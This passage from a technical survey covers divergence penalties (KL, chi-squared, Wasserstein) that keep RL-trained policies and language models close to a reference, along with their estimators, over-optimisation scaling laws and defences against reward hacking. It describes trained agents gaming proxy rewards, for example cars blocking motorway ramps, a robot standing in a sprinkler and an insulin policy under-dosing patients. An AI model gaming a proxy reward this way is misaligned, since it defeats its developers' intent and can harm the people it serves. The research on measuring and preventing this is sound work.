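where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For $p=0.9$ and a total change of half a standard deviation, the guaranteed probability is 0.78. The certificate has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but it applies to the agent with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original when nobody is attacking it.

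## Keeping language models close to a reference model

A language model is a stochastic policy whose actions are tokens and whose state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Developers usually limit its total drift during training by subtracting from the reward a penalty for distance from the frozen reference model.

### The penalised objective

For a prompt $x$, the model writes a response $y$ and receives a reward $r(x,y)$, either from a reward model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. Training maximises

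$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\Vert\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of divergence.

By the chain rule, the KL between whole responses is a sum over tokens. A training program can therefore spread the penalty along the response and subtract

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

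at token $t$, while the reward arrives at the last token. A token that has become ten times as likely as under the reference costs $2.3\beta$. A token that has become less likely earns a bonus.

If the policy could take any form, the best one would be the reference with its probabilities tilted exponentially towards reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

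Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns 1 point. At $\beta=1$, the best policy is wrong in 27 per cent of responses. At $\beta=0.1$, it is wrong about once in 22,000. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers. The KL divergence of this restricted policy from the reference is $\ln(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is the probability that the reference answers correctly. That is 0.69 nats here, and 6.9 nats for a question that the reference gets right once in a thousand attempts.

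Values of $\beta$ used in practice can be much smaller. At $\beta = 0.005$, a reward difference of 0.1 points multiplies the odds between two responses by about 485 million. With such a small coefficient, the length of training can matter as much as the penalty.

### Estimating KL from sampled text

Exact calculation would require a sum over every possible response. Programs instead sample responses from the current model and average a quantity computed from the ratio $\rho=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. Three choices are common, the last two from informal notes by John Schulman:

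$$K_1=\ln\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\ln\rho+\frac1\rho-1.$$

Policy A of the speed controller, whose KL from the reference is 0.695, shows how they behave.

| Sampled action | Probability under A | $K_1$ | $K_2$ | $K_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 0.50 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| 1 km/h | 0.45 | 2.197 | 2.414 | 1.308 |
| 10 km/h | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.695 | 1.173 | 0.695 |

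$K_1$ and $K_3$ are correct on average, but $K_2$ is not. Half of the $K_1$ samples are negative, although KL itself never is. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less, but it can fail badly when the new model rarely gives a response that the reference gives often. If the reference gives a response half the time and the new model gives it once in a million, $K_3$ for that response is nearly 500,000.

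*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a steadier estimate. A language model already computes the probability of every possible next token, so the method calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and adds up these values. The only remaining noise comes from which responses are sampled. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of $K_1$. When Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a version of the method for gradients made results more consistent between runs and more often produced models with the best available reward for their KL.

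### An accurate estimate with the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of KL, which is how KL changes with the model's weights. Changing the weights affects the average of a KL estimate by changing both how often the model produces each response and the value of the estimate for that response. Automatically differentiating an estimate in the loss function accounts only for the change in the estimate's value.

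Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences for a single choice:

- Differentiating $K_1$ gives $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, whose average is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty adds noise and has no other effect.
- Differentiating $K_3$ gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$, with the policies in the opposite order.
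- Differentiating $K_2$ gives the correct gradient, even though $K_2$ is a biased estimate of KL.

The second case matters because the widely used method GRPO puts $K_3$ in the loss. The best policy then has the form $\pi(y)=\beta\pi_0(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example with equal chances of a right and a wrong answer and $\beta=0.1$, this policy is wrong 4.8 per cent of the time, about a thousand times as often as the exponentially tilted policy. A developer who chose $\beta$ for the intended objective would get a model that stays much closer to the reference than intended.

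Differentiating each token's penalty separately introduces another error in long responses, because it leaves out the token's effect on later tokens and therefore on their penalties.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the common combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. An estimate placed in the reward acts as a fixed score for the sampled response, so the program captures only the first of the two effects. That is enough for $K_1$ because the second effect averages to zero.

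| Estimate | Placed in | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | reward | correct | stable |
| $K_1$ | loss | zero | often unstable |
| $K_3$ | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | loss | wrong | stable |

Of the two stable combinations, putting $K_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta=0.05$, its relative advantage with Qwen averaged 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on questions in physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, it averaged 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores in both combinations. The reward was a reliable check of the answer, so there was little need for a strong penalty to keep the models from exploiting errors in it.

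The penalty was more useful when the training data were stale, which is common in large training runs because they often update the model while older versions of it are still writing responses. None of the four combinations has a correct gradient in this setting, but both stable ones prevented instability that appeared without a penalty. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring KL from the model that wrote the responses, which allows unbiased gradients without reweighting the old data. This measure does not replace a penalty for drift from the original model.

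### Over-optimisation and the square root of KL

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training against it for too long can make responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised responses against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

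Two formulas fitted the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was $d(a-b\,d)$. For reinforcement learning, it was $d(a-b\ln d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

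Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. At any given KL, runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

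*Direct alignment* methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula used for reinforcement learning to win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the square root and also account for the role of data. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference chooses without regard to reward. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference is $K$ nats, a standard inequality shows that its average gain in reward is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t>0$. The value of $t$ that minimizes this bound gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.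 A policy 2 nats from the reference can therefore gain at most 2 standard deviations of reward on average, and a gain of 4 requires at least 8 nats.

The proxy's training data impose a second limit. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, then

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ nats cannot raise this ceiling. Doubling the data adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful budget. Even with $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

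Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a curve in $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0 per cent. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. They optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting sampled responses, so nobody has yet confirmed the law for models whose weights change in training. The bound also shows only where further gains stop, not how steeply the true reward falls afterwards.

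### Forgetting earlier skills

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Measuring it requires prompts only from that task, so a developer can monitor it without testing every old skill.

The same research compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot policy learned to pick up a can. When the two methods did about equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better, even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own responses, which reweights answers the model already gives, whereas fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would rarely have written. They prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient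 training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$. That policy is $\pi_0$ restricted to correct answers, which the penalised objective also approaches as $\beta$ goes to zero.

An intervention in the small image-classification task supports the explanation. The researchers calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL and fine-tuned the network on those, and it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. For language models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and the weaker correlation in *Retaining by Doing* came from KL estimates based on only 100 examples each.

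The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$, the order that GRPO's loss penalises by accident. It was only slightly better than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$, the order the loss was meant to penalise ($R^2$ of 0.96 against 0.93). In Shah and colleagues' tests outside mathematics, the intended order gave better results.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

KL also ignores which token replaces which. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a small cat and the question of what it shows. The reference puts most of its probability on "cat", one new policy on "kitten" and another on "table". KL is infinite for both new policies, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both. A transport cost places "kitten" much closer to "cat" than "table" is, just as it separated policy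 A of the speed controller from policy B.

Their method replaces the KL at each token with an entropy-regularised transport cost between the two next-token distributions. The ground cost is the straight-line distance between token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The researchers freeze these embeddings after supervised fine-tuning. Sinkhorn's algorithm computes the transport cost with $\lambda=100$, where $\lambda$ is the inverse of the earlier $\varepsilon$.

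A full cost table for the vocabulary would be too large, so Na and colleagues use two approximations. For each token, they keep the costs to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all others as infinite. At each position, they keep each policy's 128 most likely tokens and the sampled token, and pool the remaining probability into one dummy token. With these approximations, 1,000 training steps took 4.593 hours instead of 4.481, or 2.5 per cent longer, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

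The first truncation removes part of the advantage of using transport. If two policies favour tokens that are not near neighbours, moving probability directly between those tokens has an infinite transport cost. KL has the same problem, which the method was meant to avoid.

### The sign of the penalty

The program needs a penalty for each sampled token, and the dual form of the transport problem supplies it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability moved between token $i$ of the learner and token $j$ of the reference, and $C_{ij}$ the ground cost. Multipliers $\phi_i$ and $\psi_j$ enforce the row and column totals:

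$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i,j}\Big[P_{ij}C_{ij}+\frac1\lambda P_{ij}(\ln P_{ij}-1)\Big]+\sum_i\phi_i\Big(\pi_i-\sum_jP_{ij}\Big)+\sum_j\psi_j\Big(\pi_{0,j}-\sum_iP_{ij}\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P_{ij}$ to zero gives

$$C_{ij}+\frac1\lambda\ln P_{ij}-\phi_i-\psi_j=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{ij}=e^{\lambda\phi_i}\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,e^{\lambda\psi_j}.$$

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the same table in the form $u_i\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,v_j$. Matching the factors gives $u_i=e^{\lambda\phi_i}$, and therefore

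$$\phi_i=+\frac1\lambda\ln u_i.$$

The paper has a minus sign in both its proposition and its algorithm, but its proof defines $u$ as $e^{\lambda\phi}$, which implies a plus sign. The row factor $u_i$ grows when the learner gives token $i$ more probability than the reference supports, so $\beta\phi_i$ penalizes overuse of that token. A minus sign would make training reward the overuse. The measured penalties rose with KL, which suggests that the error is in the text rather than in the code that produced the results.

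### How strong the results are

GPT-4o compared responses from models trained with the transport penalty and with KL. A value above 0.5 favours transport.

| Model and task | Win rate against KL training |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, summaries | 0.608 |
| Gemma-2B, dialogue | 0.616 |
| Gemma-7B, summaries | 0.532 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, dialogue | 0.560 |

Each Gemma-2B figure comes from 50 prompts, with the sampling repeated five times. If all 250 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent range for the Gemma-2B summaries would be about 0.55 to 0.67. With the same number of comparisons, the range at 7B would be 0.47 to 0.59, which includes 0.5, or no advantage. The repetitions did not include training, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs. In a test on programming problems, which did not need an AI judge, 8.79 per cent of solutions passed with transport and 8.32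 per cent with KL.

Transport also beat five other f-divergences, but those comparisons are less informative because the printed training formula may give the wrong gradient. It adds $f(t)/t$ to the penalty for a token with probability ratio $t$. If the program treats this as a fixed score, it should use the slope $f'(t)$ instead. For KL the two differ only by a constant, which has no effect. For total variation, a token at half its reference probability should get a bonus of 0.5, but the printed formula gives it a penalty of 0.5, which lowers its probability further. Shah and colleagues linked this kind of gradient error to collapse, and it may explain why training with total variation won only 5 per cent of comparisons with KL on summaries.

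How far the transport penalty differs from KL is also uncertain. During training on summaries the two had a correlation of 0.917. Cutting Sinkhorn's algorithm from 10 rounds to 5 lowered the win rate to 0.328, which Na and colleagues attribute to incomplete convergence. The settings suggest a further explanation. They report average embedding distances of about 3.6 to 3.8 between a model's top candidate tokens on summaries. At $\lambda=100$, a distance of 3.6 gives a table entry of $e^{-360}$, so almost no probability can move between tokens in the first few rounds. If those entries are treated as zero, $k$ rounds give

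$$\phi_i=\frac1\lambda\Big[(k-1)\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}}+\ln\pi_i\Big].$$

With 10 rounds and the chosen $\beta$ of 0.05, the log-ratio has a coefficient of 0.0045, close to the KL baseline's 0.005. With 5 rounds it drops to 0.002. The penalty could therefore be KL in another form, and fewer rounds would simply weaken it. Two of Na and colleagues' results count against this explanation. They report that the algorithm converged in dialogue training, and they show a response in which KL fluctuated widely while the transport penalty was often minimal. They did not train with randomly shuffled embedding distances, which would show how much token similarity contributes.

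The judge rated summaries for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and dialogue for helpfulness. These ratings of answer quality did not measure whether the transport penalty delays over-optimisation, preserves earlier skills or prevents harmful answers.

### Similar tokens and similar meanings

A fixed embedding gives each pair of tokens the same distance in every sentence. Models learn embeddings by predicting text, so tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up close together, even when exchanging them can be harmful. For example, the distance between "5" and "9" is as small in a prescription as in a list of page numbers, so changing "take 5 mg" to "take 9 mg" counts as a small change. Removing "not" from "do not mix these" moves probability from "not" to "mix", and the ground cost between those two tokens doesn't reflect the reversal of the advice.

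Na and colleagues compared the penalties with BERTScore, which measures the similarity of whole texts. The transport penalty correlated more strongly with BERTScore than KL did, at 0.216 against 0.173 for summaries and 0.175 against 0.017 for dialogue. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation. Like the transport penalty, BERTScore relies on embeddings, so it may miss some of the same changes.

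KL also ignores meaning, but it does not reduce the penalty for replacing a digit with a similar one. The transport penalty was generally weaker than KL, and a discount on changes to digits or negations would weaken it where mistakes can do the most harm. Since the method accepts any cost table, a developer could set high costs by hand for digits, units and negations. That would help with a changed dose, but a table of token pairs gives the same change the same cost in every sentence, even though it may be trivial in one and dangerous in another.

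## Closeness to a trusted policy as a guard against reward hacking

Over-optimising a reward model is one form of *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the intended one falls. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies this definition to a single policy update. Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking relative to a trusted reference policy. It occurs when optimising the measured reward, or *proxy*, leaves the true reward lower than the reference's. An update that loses half of an earlier gain in true reward can therefore count as hacking under the first definition but not the second.

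In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the trained cars learned to block the motorway ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, which raised the average, while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The case for a distance penalty is that a proxy reward is reliable mainly on the kind of behavior the trusted policy produces. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this reason for the usual KL penalty and adds that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

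The KL penalty has had mixed results in experiments with language models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with one trained not to overrate unfamiliar responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a judge model, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

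### A bound from correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the state-action pairs that the reference visits. Elsewhere the two may differ without limit. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ under the reference, and let $J_R$ and $J_{\tilde R}$ be the corresponding returns, scaled by $1-\gamma$. Then

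$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\Vert\rho_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference and call them $Z$ and $\tilde Z$. The difference $\tilde Z-rZ$ then has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to $\pi$ changes the average of any function by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the function's standard deviation under the reference. Applying this to $\tilde Z-rZ$ and rearranging gives the bound.

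Suppose $r=0.8$ and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If its chi-squared divergence from the reference is 1, the true reward rises by at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8=0.375$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is $-0.375$, so the true reward may have fallen.

Based on the bound, one could train a policy to maximize the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A positive bound is hard to achieve with a weak proxy. The proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than a share $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. The share is 60 per cent at $r=0.8$ and 95 per cent at $r=0.3$. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy makes the bound positive. If a policy visits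 even one state-action pair that the reference never visits, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case. The rescaled true reward is $r$ times the proxy plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, and the worst possible remainder gives

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho_\pi\Vert\rho_{\pi_0})-g^2},$$

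where $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations. In the example with a divergence of 1, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to 0.46. Both bounds require a value for $r$, which a designer who cannot observe the true reward has to guess.

### Small changes in dose, large changes in blood sugar

The divergence in these bounds compares occupancy measures, whereas the usual penalty compares action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show the difference in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin.

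One trained policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference. The two policies' action probabilities were close at any one moment, but blood sugar depends on all the recent doses, and typical levels under the new policy were far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action probabilities reflects only the small change in each dose, while a penalty on occupancy also reflects the high blood sugar, because such levels are rare under the reference.

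This is the compounding over steps described earlier, and it rules out any general guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every f-divergence between action probabilities, however it is scaled, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalised proxy but lowers the true reward. Their example includes a good state and a bad state that has no exit but has the higher proxy reward. The reference leaves the good state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the new policy leaves it with twice that probability. At $\gamma=0.99$, TV in the good state is only 0.01, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from 50 to 67 per cent. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the change in action probabilities approaches zero, but the change in time spent in each state does not.

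### Results in five environments

The occupancy divergence is infeasible to calculate directly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), trains a second network to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. The network's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, which ORPO uses to penalise the reward at each step.

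They tested it on the traffic and glucose tasks and on three others. In a simulated pandemic, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost. A language model was trained with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. In a gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, plus or minus the standard deviation, at the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

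| Penalty on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, $\chi^2$ | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| States, $\chi^2$ | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| States and actions, $\chi^2$ | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
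| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| *Reference policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| *No penalty* | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| *Trained on true reward* | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

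Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the reference. The best occupancy penalty beat both action penalties in all four tasks where the two kinds differ. For the language model they are the same, because each prompt leads to a single response. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalising action probabilities did not clearly improve on the reference.

The best penalty achieved about 84 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic task and 86 per cent in the glucose task, but only 21 per cent in the pandemic task. The possible improvement is the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward.

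These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out is unavailable in practice. When Liu and colleagues reran ORPO, they also found that the trained policies still visited some state-action pairs that the reference never visits, where the penalty should be infinite. The second network had received too few updates to recognise these pairs, and training it for longer greatly reduced such visits.

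### When no penalty weight works

The weak result on the pandemic task may mean that a good policy has to behave very differently from the reference. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether a penalty can still separate good departures from bad ones in that case. They trained three policies in each of four gridworlds. The trusted policy learned in a version of the task with no opportunity to hack, the hacking policy learned from the observed reward, and the intended policy learned from the true reward. They then asked whether any weight $\lambda>0$ on the occupancy divergence would give the intended policy a higher penalised score than both of the others.

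Let $J_F$, $J_O$ and $J_H$ be the observed returns of the trusted, intended and hacking policies, and $D_O$ and $D_H$ the distances of the last two from the trusted one. If the hacking policy is the more distant, the weight must satisfy

$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}\ <\ \lambda\ <\ \frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}.$$

The penalty weight must be below the upper limit for the intended policy to beat the trusted one, and above the lower limit for it to beat the hacking policy. Suppose the trusted policy earns 10, the intended policy earns 12 at distance 4, and the hacking policy earns 20 at distance 5. The weight would have to be both below 0.5 and above 8, so no weight works. With these returns, a suitable weight exists only if the hacking policy is more than 20 units from the trusted policy. If the intended and hacking policies are equally far from it, their penalties cancel out and the one with the higher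 observed return wins, which is normally the hacking policy.

The researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds per gridworld. The trained agents produced only Q-values, so the researchers made the policies stochastic in two ways. The softmax policies choose actions with higher Q-values more often, and the ε-greedy policies take the best action 95 per cent of the time and choose at random otherwise. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight exists.

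| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In 118 of the 160 cases, no weight worked. None worked in Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent should collect diamonds worth 1 point each per step, but a switch makes rocks appear worth 10. Offsetting a false reward that large would require a very large difference in distance. The choice between softmax and ε-greedy policies mattered more than the choice of divergence, which suggests that the measured distances depend heavily on how the agent explores.

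The test is stricter than the one Laidlaw and colleagues used. To pass, the penalty must favour the fully trained intended policy, but a learner trained with the penalty could settle on another policy that improves slightly on the reference without hacking. That may be why ORPO did so well on the tomato-watering task in one paper while the penalty mostly failed the test in the other, although the two papers also used different reference policies.

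Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Before learning from a surprising new experience, the agent forecasts how doing so would change its policy, and it rejects the experience if its current estimates rate the resulting policy lower. This method performed about as well as training on the true reward in these gridworlds and in three robot tasks. It requires initial data free of hacking instead of a trusted policy, and it fails if the agent already assigns a high value to the hack.

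*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for language models trained against an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training records look the same whichever accepted answers are wrong, so an update that suppresses the wrong answers in one case suppresses correct ones in another. No rule that relies only on those records, including a distance penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as audits of some accepted answers. The bound for correlated proxies avoids this limit because it assumes such information, in the form of $r$, and guarantees less.

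### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even if the policy stays extremely close to the reference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies equal to the true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

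One such policy raises the total probability of responses whose reward exceeds a threshold $t$ from $q$ to $p$, keeping relative probabilities the same among those responses and among the rest. The KL divergence is then about $p\ln(p/q)$, while the average reward rises by at least about $p\,t$. When the reward has heavy tails, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so as $t$ increases, $p can be reduced at a rate that makes the divergence vanish while the increase in average reward keeps growing.

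Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge1$, so its average reward is 1.5. The new policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 16 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.01 | 0.22 | 151 |
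| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001 | 0.034 | 1,501 |
| 100,000,000 | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 15,001 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference in 9,999 responses out of 10,000 and still multiplies the average reward by 10,000. If the true utility has light tails, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as KL goes to zero, so practically all of the gain is error. When the reward itself has light tails, a large gain requires a large KL. If the reference exceeded a reward of $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the share of responses with rewards above 10,000 to 1 per cent would add about 100 points to the average reward and about 100 nats to the KL.

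The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which suits language models, and it doesn't require the error to be independent of the utility. Strictly speaking, real reward models cannot have heavy tails, because a model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, but their rewards could still behave as if heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add only 0.026 to the average reward.

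The result also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may never find them, depending on how it proceeds. They also prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true utility, weakening the KL penalty raises that utility without limit. But real errors are probably not independent of utility, which Kwa and colleagues suggest is why over-optimisation occurs even with light-tailed reward models.

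One remedy is to bound the reward, but this can create a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent whose rewards are clipped at a moderate loss would have no reason to prefer that loss to a ruinous one.

Another option is to change the divergence. In each row of the table, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about equal to $t$, so it grows much faster than the average reward. More generally, if the reward's standard deviation is finite, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits the gain to that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to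 a better reward model than KL did.

### Imitating a trusted policy

All these results treat the reference as trustworthy, but in language-model training the reference only imitates people. Cohen and colleagues note that training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\Vert\text{imitator})$ small. Even if $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\text{imitator})$ is also small, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\text{person})$ can be large, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If a person never does something and the imitator does it one time in a thousand, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\text{person})$ is infinite for a policy $\pi$ identical to the imitator.

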